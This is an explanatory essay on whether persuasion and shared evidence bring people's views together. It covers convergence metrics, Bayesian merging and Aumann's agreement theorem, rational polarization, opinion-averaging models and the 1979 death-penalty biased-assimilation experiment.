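# Do persuasion and sharing one's values lead people to agree? What the evidence says

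## What it means for views to converge, and how to measure it

Persuasion is a change in what someone thinks or does, caused by a message or conversation meant to produce it. People's views converge when they get closer together, no matter who moved. People who argue for a position or explain what they care about usually hope the listener will move closer to their view. Psychologists, political scientists, economists and philosophers have studied when that happens. Their findings matter to anyone who wants to get others to agree, including people who think advanced AI is dangerous and want the companies building it to act on that view.

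Persuasion can change people's views without bringing them closer together. If a speech moves everyone in an audience by the same amount in the same direction, they remain as divided as before. Neither persuasion nor convergence guarantees progress towards the truth, since everyone at a meeting can come to agree on something false. Before judging whether an attempt at persuasion has worked, it helps to know what kind of thing the parties disagree about.

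### Facts, values, interests and attitudes

Two neighbours may differ in four ways over a carbon tax, a charge on fuels based on how much carbon dioxide they release. They may disagree about whether the tax would cut emissions, which is a question of fact that evidence bears on. They may also disagree about whether it is fair to charge a poor household the same rate as a rich one, which is a question of values. If one drives an hour to work and the other takes the tram, the tax would cost them different amounts, so their interests would differ even if they agreed about every fact and principle. Finally, one may support the tax while the other opposes it. This is a difference in attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable views of a particular thing.

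Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for climate policies depended on three perceptions: whether the policy would reduce emissions, how it would affect low-income households, and how it would affect the respondent's own household. They also showed some respondents educational videos. Videos that explained how the policies work raised support, while videos about the damage from climate change did not. Stantcheva (2024), in *Perceptions, Mindsets and Beliefs Shaping Policy views*, reports that the damage videos did make people more concerned about climate change, but that concern was a poor predictor of which policies they would back. A researcher who measured only concern would therefore have missed that these videos failed to raise support for the policies.

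Values are broader than attitudes and underlie them. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic values is widely used, describes values as standards that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Most attitudes involve several values, so two people with all the same values can still clash because they rank them differently. Interests are distinct from values. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a set of propositions in the sociology of conflict, defines a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between what two parties want from decisions about dividing a scarce resource. Its first proposition is that such a conflict grows more intense when the parties explicitly derive their positions from opposed values.

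The philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) based much of his ethics on the difference between disagreeing in belief and disagreeing in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* recounts his example of a wage dispute, in which a union and a company disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and whether wages should go up. They could come to agree about the cost of living and still disagree about wages. In another of his examples, a mother worries that football is dangerous, and her son agrees that it is but still wants to play. Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

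Agreement on a policy is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the values and beliefs behind it. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. Two of the groups involved put the environment first, but one wanted the road closed because it thought the road harmed the forest, while the other wanted it open because it thought tourism would win the forest more supporters. A third group, which put the local community first, sided with the second in wanting the road open.

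The typical policy dispute may be less about facts than one would hope. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed 134 specialists in labour and public economics at leading American universities. The economists' policy positions were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates of the relevant economic quantities. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), Stantcheva found something similar among the American public. Democrats and Republicans differed on taxes because of their ideas of fairness and views of government, much more than because of their beliefs about economic efficiency.

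These are mostly correlations, and the categories overlap. Someone who believes that redistribution badly damages the economy may therefore report caring less about equality, so an answer about values may reflect a belief about facts. Fuchs and colleagues considered and rejected this objection, but admitted that they found it hard to devise a test. Stantcheva's experiment helps a little. A video on who gains and loses from taxes increased support for progressive taxation, while a video on economic costs had no effect.

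### Moving, and moving closer

Suppose five people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 10, and give scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the variance, which is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of people. Here it is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, about 2.2 points.

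Now they hear a talk about the tax. The table shows some of what might happen.

| After the talk | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean reversion | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rises by one | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 5 | undefined | 1 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| The first and last people swap places | 8, 4, 5, 6, 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 | −0.4 |

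If everyone rises by one, the talk has persuaded all five people but brought no two of them closer together. When opposed groups move this way, it is called parallel updating. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the group has converged, but average support for the tax hasn't changed, so a speaker who wanted to increase that support has failed. The swap is the easiest to miss because a chart of the group's opinions would look the same before and after, even though two people have completely reversed their positions.

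*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) combines three measures that separate these cases. The measures are meant for deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses policy in small groups and answers a survey before and after. A person's score is *x* before the discussion and *y* after it.

Variance change is the percentage by which the spread of opinion grew or shrank:

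$$\text{variance change} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) - \mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} \times 100\%$$

For the five people who moved halfway to the mean, it is −75%.

Mean reversion captures whether people who started high tended to come down and people who started low tended to go up. It is the correlation between the starting score and the change, with the sign reversed:

$$\text{mean reversion} = -\,\mathrm{corr}(x,\; y - x)$$

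Mean reversion is undefined when everyone changes by the same amount. In the swap, it is 0.95, close to the maximum, even though the group is as far apart as before. High mean reversion is therefore evidence of convergence only if the variance has also fallen.

Rank correlation, in the form of Kendall's tau, captures whether people kept their places relative to one another. Take every possible pair of people, count the pairs that stay in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that reverse (*D*), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

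$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five people make ten pairs. In the swap, three pairs keep their order and seven reverse, which gives (3 − 7) / 10 = −0.4. Goyal and colleagues treat reshuffling as a possible sign that people have reconsidered their views, whereas a uniform drift to the middle might just be conformity. That seems reasonable, though careless answers also reshuffle people.

Variance is one of several measures of distance, and it can fall even as a group splits into two camps. For example, a group whose scores go from 1, 5, 5, 5 and 9 to 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7 has split in this way, but its variance has dropped from 8 to 4. The review *Opinion dynamics (2025)* calls spread "dispersion" and division into two camps "bimodality", and adds another sense of polarization in which people's opinions on different topics line up. An appendix to *SimPol (2026)*, a simulation of political beliefs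 in Europe, adopts an existing list of nine senses, none of which guarantees the others. In *What Societies Are Polarized About (2026)*, which uses data on political attitudes in 155 countries, wide spread and division into two camps were, if anything, negatively correlated in the main comparison (−0.31 or −0.49, depending on the method). With so many measures available, a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can probably find one that shows convergence.

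Another way to measure convergence is the distance between a group's two most extreme members. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection (2026)* used this measure in an experiment where some people prepared for a group discussion by reflecting with the help of an AI system. Over the whole experiment, they changed their opinions about as much as the control participants did (0.73 versus 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). But during the discussion, the gap between extremes narrowed by 0.56 points in their groups and by 0.37 in the control groups, so the amount of opinion change was a poor guide to the amount of convergence.

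Whether views converge also depends on whether one compares people within a group or compares the groups with each other. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates (2017)*, people made numerical estimates, discussed them in small groups and then revised them. Estimates moved closer together within each group, but the groups' averages moved further apart.

The natural scale for factual claims is credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. If one person's credence in a claim is 0.7 and another's is 0.3, they are 0.4 apart. Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, asked 238 people how much they disagreed with a series of characters, and found that the answers depended on how extreme the views were as well as on the distance between them. Asking people whether they feel closer after a conversation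 is therefore a poor substitute for asking each of them, before and after, what they think.

### What would have happened anyway

People's survey answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. A study can account for this with a control group, people who answer the same questions at the same times without receiving the message or joining the discussion. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random.

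One reason for having such a group is regression to the mean. A survey answer is partly a settled view and partly noise, such as a mood or a hasty reading of the question. People who give very high scores are more likely than others to have had their scores raised by noise. That probably won't happen next time, so they appear to moderate. The effect is large. Goyal and colleagues point out that if people picked numbers from 0 to 10 at random on both occasions, mean reversion would be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

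Answering a survey twice also changes people's answers, perhaps because the first round makes them think. In the larger of the two polls for which Goyal and colleagues had a control group, 6,101 people answered 71 questions twice with no briefing or discussion. Their views still converged. Variance rose on only two questions, and the median change was a 6.8% fall. Regression to the mean does not explain this, because equal noise in both rounds would not change the overall spread. The respondents' rank order also changed a good deal, with a median tau of about 0.30. Their mean reversion was 0.58, against 0.59 for the people who took part in the discussions, so nearly all of the apparent softening would have appeared anyway.

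People may also say they agree in order to please the researcher. Someone who has just heard an hour of argument for a carbon tax can guess which answer the researcher wants. A control group that does nothing only partly solves this, because its members have heard no talk that hints at the wanted answer. It is better to give them an hour on an unrelated subject, or to ask everyone the important questions in a separate survey with no visible link to the talk.

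Timing matters for a similar reason. People who answer as the event closes still have the arguments and the other participants fresh in their minds. Weeks later, they have returned to their friends and their usual news, and may have returned to their old opinions too. A follow-up shows whether the change lasted if the researchers also question the control group again and report how many people dropped out. If it is mainly the unmoved participants who stop replying, the effect will seem to last longer than it did.

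People can make a lasting change in what they say without changing what they do. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely assert that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as though they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that such people hold the belief or that they lack it. His argument is philosophical and gives no estimate of how common this gap is, but it is reason enough to treat a vote, a purchase or a resignation as separate evidence from a survey answer.

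### How big is the change?

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations. To turn one back into something concrete, multiply by the SD of the original answers. On the policy questions that Fuchs and colleagues put to economists, scored from 0 to 100, the typical SD was about 29. An effect of 0.1 SD on such a scale is 2.9 points. An SD of 29 is also what one gets when answers lie evenly across the whole scale, and in that case moving everyone up by 2.9 points carries about 3 people in every 100 across the midpoint. Support would go from, say, 50% to 53%, a rise of 3 percentage points. (If the answers formed a bell curve around the midpoint, it would be about 4.)

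An effect size depends on which standard deviation (SD) the researchers divide by. Goyal and colleagues report that Kendall's tau was typically 0.043 lower among people who took part in discussions than in the control group, and give the effect size as −1.64. They divided by the SD of the differences across survey questions, whereas most studies of persuasion divide by the SD across people. Their effect size is enormous by the usual conventions, but it reflects how consistently the difference appeared across questions, and the difference itself is small.

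### Closer to each other, or closer to the truth

People can converge on a wrong answer. Suppose the five scores are estimates of the percentage by which a tax would cut emissions, and the true figure is 8. The estimates are off by 3 points on average. If everyone moves halfway to the group's mean, the variance falls by three quarters, but the average error is still 3 points, and the one person who was right has moved to 6.5. If each person instead raises their original estimate by one point, the average error falls to 2.4 points without any convergence.

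Measures of spread can't show whether the view people converge on is accurate. *Opinion dynamics* notes that polarization is at its minimum whenever everybody holds the same opinion, even if that opinion is extreme. Checking accuracy requires an outside standard, such as a known answer or the outcome of an event people had forecast. Many of the disputes people care about most have no such standard yet, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have right answers.

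### A checklist for claims about changed minds

- What moved: a belief about facts, an attitude or a value? Or did the parties strike a bargain between their interests, with nobody's view changing?
- Did the average shift, did the spread shrink, or did people trade places? Did the researchers choose their measure in advance?
- How much did a control group change over the same period?
- Could the participants guess which answer the researchers wanted?
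- Did anyone ask again weeks later, and how many people had dropped out by then?
- Did anybody act differently?
- How large is the effect in points on the original scale?
- If the question has a right answer, did people end up nearer to it?

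## When shared evidence should bring agreement, and when it need not

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart argue that two reasonable people who see the same evidence need not come to agree. They reject the common view that such people will agree, which they call the optimistic thesis about learning. If that thesis were true, anyone who still disagreed after seeing all the evidence would have to be making a mistake.

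The usual standard of reasonableness in this literature is Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move someone from their prior, the credence they had before it arrived. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1, because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. To update, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

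$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds}$$

### Evidence that both people read the same way

Suppose one person has a credence of 0.8 that a carbon tax would cut emissions, and another has a credence of 0.2. Both consider a new study's result four times as probable if the tax cuts emissions as if it doesn't. The first person's odds rise from 4 to 16, and the second person's from 1/4 to 1. Then a second, independent study comes out with the same likelihood ratio.

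| | First person | Second person | Gap in credence | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.77 |
| After one study | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 2.77 |
| After two studies | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 2.77 |

The last column uses the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each study adds the same amount (1.39) to both people's log-odds and the gap between them never changes. On that scale, this is parallel updating. The credences get closer only because they cannot exceed 1.

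Which scale matters depends on the decision. If both people would back the tax at any credence above 0.5, they now agree for practical purposes. But if the claim were that a reactor is safe, one would think there was a 1.5% chance that it was unsafe and the other a 20% chance, and they might well disagree about whether to switch it on.

The gap in credence can also grow. If the two people had started at 0.20 and 0.015, the first study would have taken them to 0.50 and 0.06, and the second to 0.80 and 0.20. The gap would have risen from 0.18 to 0.60, even though both had updated correctly. Two more studies would bring it back to 0.18. An experimenter who stopped too early could easily conclude that the evidence had driven them apart.

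### Enough evidence in common

If such studies keep coming, the second person eventually catches up for most purposes. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out. Two people watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. They start with different probability distributions, *P* and *Q*, over how the whole stream will go. Suppose that *Q* gives probability zero to everything that *P* gives probability zero. Then the largest disagreement between them about anything in the rest of the stream shrinks to nothing as the number of observations, *n*, grows:

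$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| \to 0$$

This happens with probability 1 according to *Q*. If *P* also assigns probability zero to every event that *Q* does, it happens with probability 1 according to both. That means the two people must agree on what is possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. They can still disagree as much as they like about what is probable.

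The proof uses a running score: the probability that *Q* gave to everything observed so far, divided by the probability that *P* gave to it. By *P*'s probabilities, the expected next value of this score always equals its present value. Because the score also can never fall below zero, it must eventually settle. The condition about what the two people rule out means that, by *Q*'s probabilities, it settles above zero. Once it has settled, new observations no longer favour either person's predictions over the other's, which is only possible if their predictions have become the same.

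In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic starts out thinking a coin has a 0.11 chance of landing heads, and an optimist thinks 0.89. Their views are about as firm as if both had begun with an open mind, and then the sceptic had seen seven tails in a row and the optimist seven heads. After *n* shared tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by 7 / (*n* + 9), which is 0.24 after 20 tosses and 0.01 after 600. Agreement about everything takes longer. In a simulation with 600 tosses, *d* was still 0.23, mostly because the two disagreed a little about the coin's exact bias.

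The theorem is weaker than it may seem. If one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, their opinions will never merge, even though neither considers any finite run of tosses impossible. One could object that such people are dogmatic and that reasonable people keep an open mind. Nielsen and Stewart reply that when there are enough possibilities, such as all infinite sequences of tosses, every prior has to give probability zero to some of them, and no principle determines which. They also point out that the theorem only shows that each person *expects* to merge with the other. It doesn't cover what happens if the world turns out to be one to which a person gave probability zero.

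In practice, the bigger problem may be that the evidence has to be complete, meaning that it eventually settles every question at issue. Yearly emissions figures, however many there are, may never settle what emissions would have been without the tax. The theorem also sets no deadline, so we can't use it to work out whether two people should agree by the end of a meeting or the end of the century.

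### Different evidence, same starting point

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same evidence, whereas *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers people with the same prior and different evidence. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

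Knowing each other's credences isn't enough to guarantee agreement. In a version of Aumann's example, a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and the claim is that it is in box 1 or box 4. Anna learns only whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two. Ben learns only whether it is in box 4. The ball is in box 1. Anna has narrowed it down to boxes 1 and 2, so her credence in the claim is 1/2. Ben has narrowed it down to boxes 1, 2 and 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, yet they disagree. But Ben can't be sure that Anna knows his credence. For all he knows, the ball is in box 3, in which case Anna couldn't tell whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

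Now suppose they talk. Ben announces his 1/3, which rules out box 4. Anna knew that already, so she answers that she is still at 1/2. If the ball had been in box 3, she would have located it from Ben's announcement and dropped to 0. So Ben learns from her answer that the ball is in box 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well. More generally, in the set-up of *The Complexity of Agreement*, each message can only narrow down what a person who never forgets considers possible. With finitely many possibilities the narrowing must stop, and Aumann's theorem implies that the two people then agree.

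The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that the two people commonly know to contain the truth (boxes 1 and 2, at the end of the conversation). This set consists of whole blocks, where each block is a group of possibilities that Anna can't tell apart. Her credence is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every block. The probability of the claim within the whole set is an average over the blocks, so it must equal her credence. The same reasoning applies to Ben's blocks and his credence. Since Anna and Ben share a prior, they assign the claim the same probability within the set, so their credences are equal.

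People can agree in this way without having pooled what they know. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, Anna sees only the first result and Ben only the second, and the claim is that the two results match. Each has a credence of 0.5 whatever they saw, so exchanging credences teaches them nothing. But if either told the other what they saw, the other would know whether the claim is true. Asking for someone's reasons is therefore often worthwhile even when they already share your conclusion.

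Real conversations also fall far short of Aumann's conditions. In one of Aumann's examples, two people privately toss the same coin several times, without knowing how many tosses the other made, and then announce credences of 2/3 and 1/3. To respond properly, each has to estimate how much evidence the other has, announce a new credence, and repeat until the numbers match. They must also trust each other to report honestly and calculate correctly.

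Aumann's theorem also assumes a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure. He noted that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do disagree heartily. But he didn't find this conclusive, because they may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

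### How the same evidence can push people apart

In the carbon tax example, both people gave each study the same likelihood ratio, but people can disagree about that ratio. Suppose two people have a credence of 0.5 that a pesticide is safe, and the manufacturer publishes a reassuring study. One trusts the company and thinks the study is four times as probable if the pesticide is safe. The other thinks the company rushes out reassuring studies mainly when it has something to hide, so the study is twice as probable if the pesticide is dangerous, which is a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Their credences become 0.80 and 0.33. A second study like the first would move them further apart, to 0.94 and 0.20.

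Only a particular kind of distrust has this effect. Someone who thought the company would publish the same study regardless of the truth would use a ratio of 1 and stay at 0.5. Distrust can also spread between topics. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes a model in which people investigate several questions and share their results, but distrust the results of people whose beliefs differ from their own. They end up in factions that disagree about every question, even though nothing else in the model links the questions.

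Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out more generally when the same evidence can move people who reason correctly in opposite directions. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, while Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

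Their most detailed example concerns a well-known experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies about whether it deters crime, and both groups became surer of their original view. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter who is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but only 20% confident that most experts think so. The opponent's numbers are the other way round. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of finding the correct answer if the experts are right, but that the experts' bias reduces this to 50% if they are wrong. The probability of two conflicting studies (in a given order) is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so the conflict is evidence that the experts are wrong. Since each person thinks that most experts probably disagree with them, each becomes surer of their own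 view. The supporter's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and the opponent's falls from 20% to 12%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment couldn't rule out this reasoning, not that the participants used it. They also prove that people must all move in the same direction if they agree about how the claim, the evidence and their background beliefs are related, and if those background beliefs affect the evidence only through the claim. Opposite movement requires a background belief that bears on the evidence in some other way, like the view about experts. When the researchers generated probabilities at random for structures with such a belief, people diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of cases. That is often enough to be worth checking for, though random probabilities aren't much of a guide to people's real beliefs.

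Shared evidence can even make two people disagree about a claim they had agreed on. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart borrow from earlier work, two people have credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in some proposition *G*. Before a fair coin is tossed, both have a credence of 0.5 in a second claim, that either *G* is true and the coin lands heads, or *G* is false and it lands tails. When they see the coin land heads, their credences in the second claim become 0.1 and 0.9, because it is now true if and only if *G* is. The two people are no further apart overall than they were, even though the change looks like dramatic polarization. Their existing disagreement about *G* now applies to the second claim too.

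Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, extends the idea to a whole population. The people in the model see the same evidence and agree about how every belief bears on every other. They differ only in their initial credences in certain background beliefs. If they read a series of articles about a vaccine, for example, their trust in scientists affects how they interpret the articles, and the articles change their trust in scientists and therefore their views on climate change. Freeborn finds that their beliefs can either converge or split along factional lines, with views on different topics becoming correlated, but can't scatter in all directions. Freeborn notes that these people would converge if the evidence were enough to settle all of their beliefs, so the model is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

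Freeborn (2023) showed that linked beliefs can polarize rationally. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) explains how this fits with the idea that evidence brings people together. Shared evidence brings people's complete sets of beliefs closer, but it can push their credences in a particular claim further apart, possibly the very claim they are arguing about.

This suggests that a persuader should look for the background belief behind a disagreement. A companion paper, *Change My View*, by the same three researchers, makes the point with a simple model, alongside a study of debates on the forum ChangeMyView. If a claim depends only on some background belief, and people agree on how it depends, then:

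$$\text{gap on the claim} = \delta \times \text{gap on the background belief}$$

Here *δ* is how much more probable the claim is if the background belief is true than if it is false. If *δ* is 0.5 and two people are 0.6 apart on whether a source is reliable, they will be 0.3 apart on the claim. The paper also claims that narrowing the gap on the background belief before the evidence arrives guarantees a proportional reduction in disagreement afterwards, which is too strong. As the carbon tax example showed, people at 0.80 and 0.20 end up 0.44 apart after one study with a ratio of 4, and so do people at 0.20 and 0.015, though the second pair started much closer together. The advice to look for the background belief still seems good.

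### Can people rationally expect to polarize?

None of these models allows a rational person to predict which way their credence will move. Under standard Bayesian reasoning, if you expect tomorrow's evidence to raise your credence, you should raise it now. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that people make such predictions all the time. When the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school, he had no view on whether there is a real distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. But most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict what he would come to think at each. He chose Oxford, but the choice itself gave him no evidence about the distinction.

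Dorst thinks that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure how one ought to respond to it. The main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word, and she knows that there is a 50% chance that it can. If there is a word, she finds it half the time and becomes certain. If she doesn't find one, she may still be picking up subtle hints from the letters, but she can't tell how far to trust them. In Dorst's model, her credence should then rise to 2/3 if there is a word she has missed, and fall to 1/3 if there is no word. Her average credence after the search is:

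$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.58$$

She can therefore expect her credence to rise from 0.5, even though in every case it moves towards the truth. Over a long series of such searches, she will predictably become confident that more than half of the strings are completable. Dorst suggests that political arguments work similarly. Recognising a flaw one has found in an argument is easier than being sure there isn't one, so people who scrutinise the other side's arguments more closely than their own will move further apart in their views.

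A standard Bayesian would say that Haley learns only whether she found a word. Her credence should then be 1 if she did and 1/3 if she didn't, so her average credence is exactly 0.5. Dorst replies that this version is never more accurate than the ambiguous one, and sometimes less, because it ignores the hints.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Haley either observes the hints or doesn't. If she does, she can have a prior about how often they accompany a real word, and the ambiguity disappears. On this view, predictable drift results when people with limited minds approximate Bayes' rule, and they should treat it as a fault. A commenter adds that one could make money from Haley by buying two bets from her now, one on "word" at 50 cents and one on "no word" at the lower price she expects to accept later. This doesn't work as it stands,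 because Haley currently values the second bet at 50 cents too and has no reason to sell it for less.

The objection about observation is harder to answer. Haley knows that only half the strings are completable and that her average credence will be 0.58, so she knows she will be too confident on average. Dorst replies that Haley can't tell which occasions call for a correction. Both sides agree that human beliefs drift predictably, and much of the dispute is over whether "rational" should describe the best a person with imperfect self-knowledge can do, or an ideal that nobody meets.

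### Models in which people average

A separate family of models ignores evidence and assumes that people move towards those they listen to. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Each weight *w* measures how much person *i* listens to person *j*, and each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone keeps some weight on their own opinion, and at least one person's opinion reaches everybody else directly or through others, the group always ends up in complete agreement.

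The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed one thing. In their model, people also keep some weight, *s*, on the opinion they started with:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\, x_i(0) + (1 - s_i) \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause instead changed the model so that people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own.

The table applies these models to the five people from the previous section, who scored their support for a carbon tax at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. In both rows, everyone gives half weight to the group's mean. The other half goes to their own current score in the DeGroot row and to their starting score in the Friedkin–Johnsen row.

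| Model | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4.25, 4.75, 5, 5.25, 5.75 | all at 5 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | no further change |
| Hegselmann–Krause, within 2 points | 3, 4.25, 5, 5.75, 7 | 4.08, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 5.92 | all at 5 |
| Hegselmann–Krause, within 1 point | 2, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 8 | 2, 5, 5, 5, 8 | no further change |

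After one round, the first two models give identical results, so a survey taken then couldn't show whether more discussion would bring full agreement or no further movement. The last two rows differ only in how tolerant people are. A tolerance of two points produces consensus, while a tolerance of one leaves a middle group and two people whom nobody listens to.

Where a group ends up also depends on who has influence. If the person at 8 never changes their score and the other four give half weight to that person and half to themselves, everyone will end up at 8, whether or not 8 is a sensible score. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives an example of the same problem, in which a "Senate" of a hundred people determines everyone else's opinion. The chance that the whole population is wrong then stays the same however large the population grows.

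Averaging opinions is a crude way to respond to evidence. Suppose two people who know nothing about a coin each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each should have a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. If they pool their evidence, they have seen two heads and should move to 3/4, but averaging leaves them at 2/3. Dorst lists Hegselmann and Krause's model among those in which people should expect their updates to make them less accurate. These models may still describe what people in groups do.

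### Does lasting disagreement show that someone is irrational?

In an excerpt from *Are Disagreements Honest?* published by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson cite Aumann's theorem and argue that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so anyone who hears it and doesn't adjust their own view is ignoring that information. People could defend their disagreement by saying that they have different priors, but Cowen and Hanson think the prior that typically sustains disagreement is a person's belief that they reason better than others do, an attitude people disapprove of in someone else. They conclude that most disagreement is dishonest, meaning that people deceive themselves and fail to meet their own standards, not that they lie.

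This seems to me to be about right for one kind of case, and much too strong as a general rule.

It fits people who accept that their opponents are as informed, intelligent and honest as they are, can't name any background belief on which they differ, and still don't change their view at all. Philosophers disagree even about these people. As Freeborn and colleagues summarise the debate, Adam Elga holds that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. Thomas Kelly replies that someone who has already examined the evidence behind a peer's opinion may count that evidence twice by also deferring to the opinion.

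In most disputes, the conditions of the theorems don't hold. Lasting disagreement shows that at least one condition has failed, but not which one. The two people may have different priors, have seen different evidence, or doubt each other's honesty. They may disagree about what the evidence would look like if the claim were true, or not have seen enough of it yet. One or both may also be irrational. These models give no reason to think irrationality is rare, but they do show that disagreement alone is poor evidence of it.

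A better test is to ask people in advance how each possible result would change their credence. By Bayes' rule, if one result would raise it, the opposite result has to lower it. The person who distrusts the pesticide company can pass this test by saying that they would have been reassured if the company had released no study. Someone who would have taken both the study and its absence as signs of danger fails, whatever their prior.

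### Values

Aumann's theorem and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem are about the probabilities of events, and neither implies that people's values must converge. As in Stevenson's wage dispute, people could agree about all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Evidence can change what people want when their wishes rest on factual beliefs, but the theorems give no reason to expect agreement on wishes that don't.

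The averaging models apply to values too, since the numbers in them can stand for any opinion. But they assume that people move towards the opinions of those they listen to, and don't explain why anyone should do that when the question is about values.

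## Giving evidence to people who disagree

When people who disagree see the same evidence, most of them move a little in its direction, whichever side they start on, and the two sides stay roughly as far apart as they were. For decades, many psychologists and political scientists thought that evidence against people's views tended to entrench them, but better-designed experiments suggest that this is rare.

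### The death penalty experiment

The idea that evidence entrenches people owes a lot to *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), the experiment that Jern and colleagues showed could have a rational explanation. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each of the 48 read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. For each study, the students first read a brief summary of the result, then a description of the methods, some criticisms and a reply to them. At both stages they rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

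The students thought better of the study that agreed with them. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than that of the other study, while opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation: accepting evidence that supports one's view at face value and looking for flaws in the rest. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) later found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them.

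By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable. The details of the studies seem to have mattered. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points towards the contrary study when they had seen only its result, but 0.7 points the other way once they had read the methods and criticisms.

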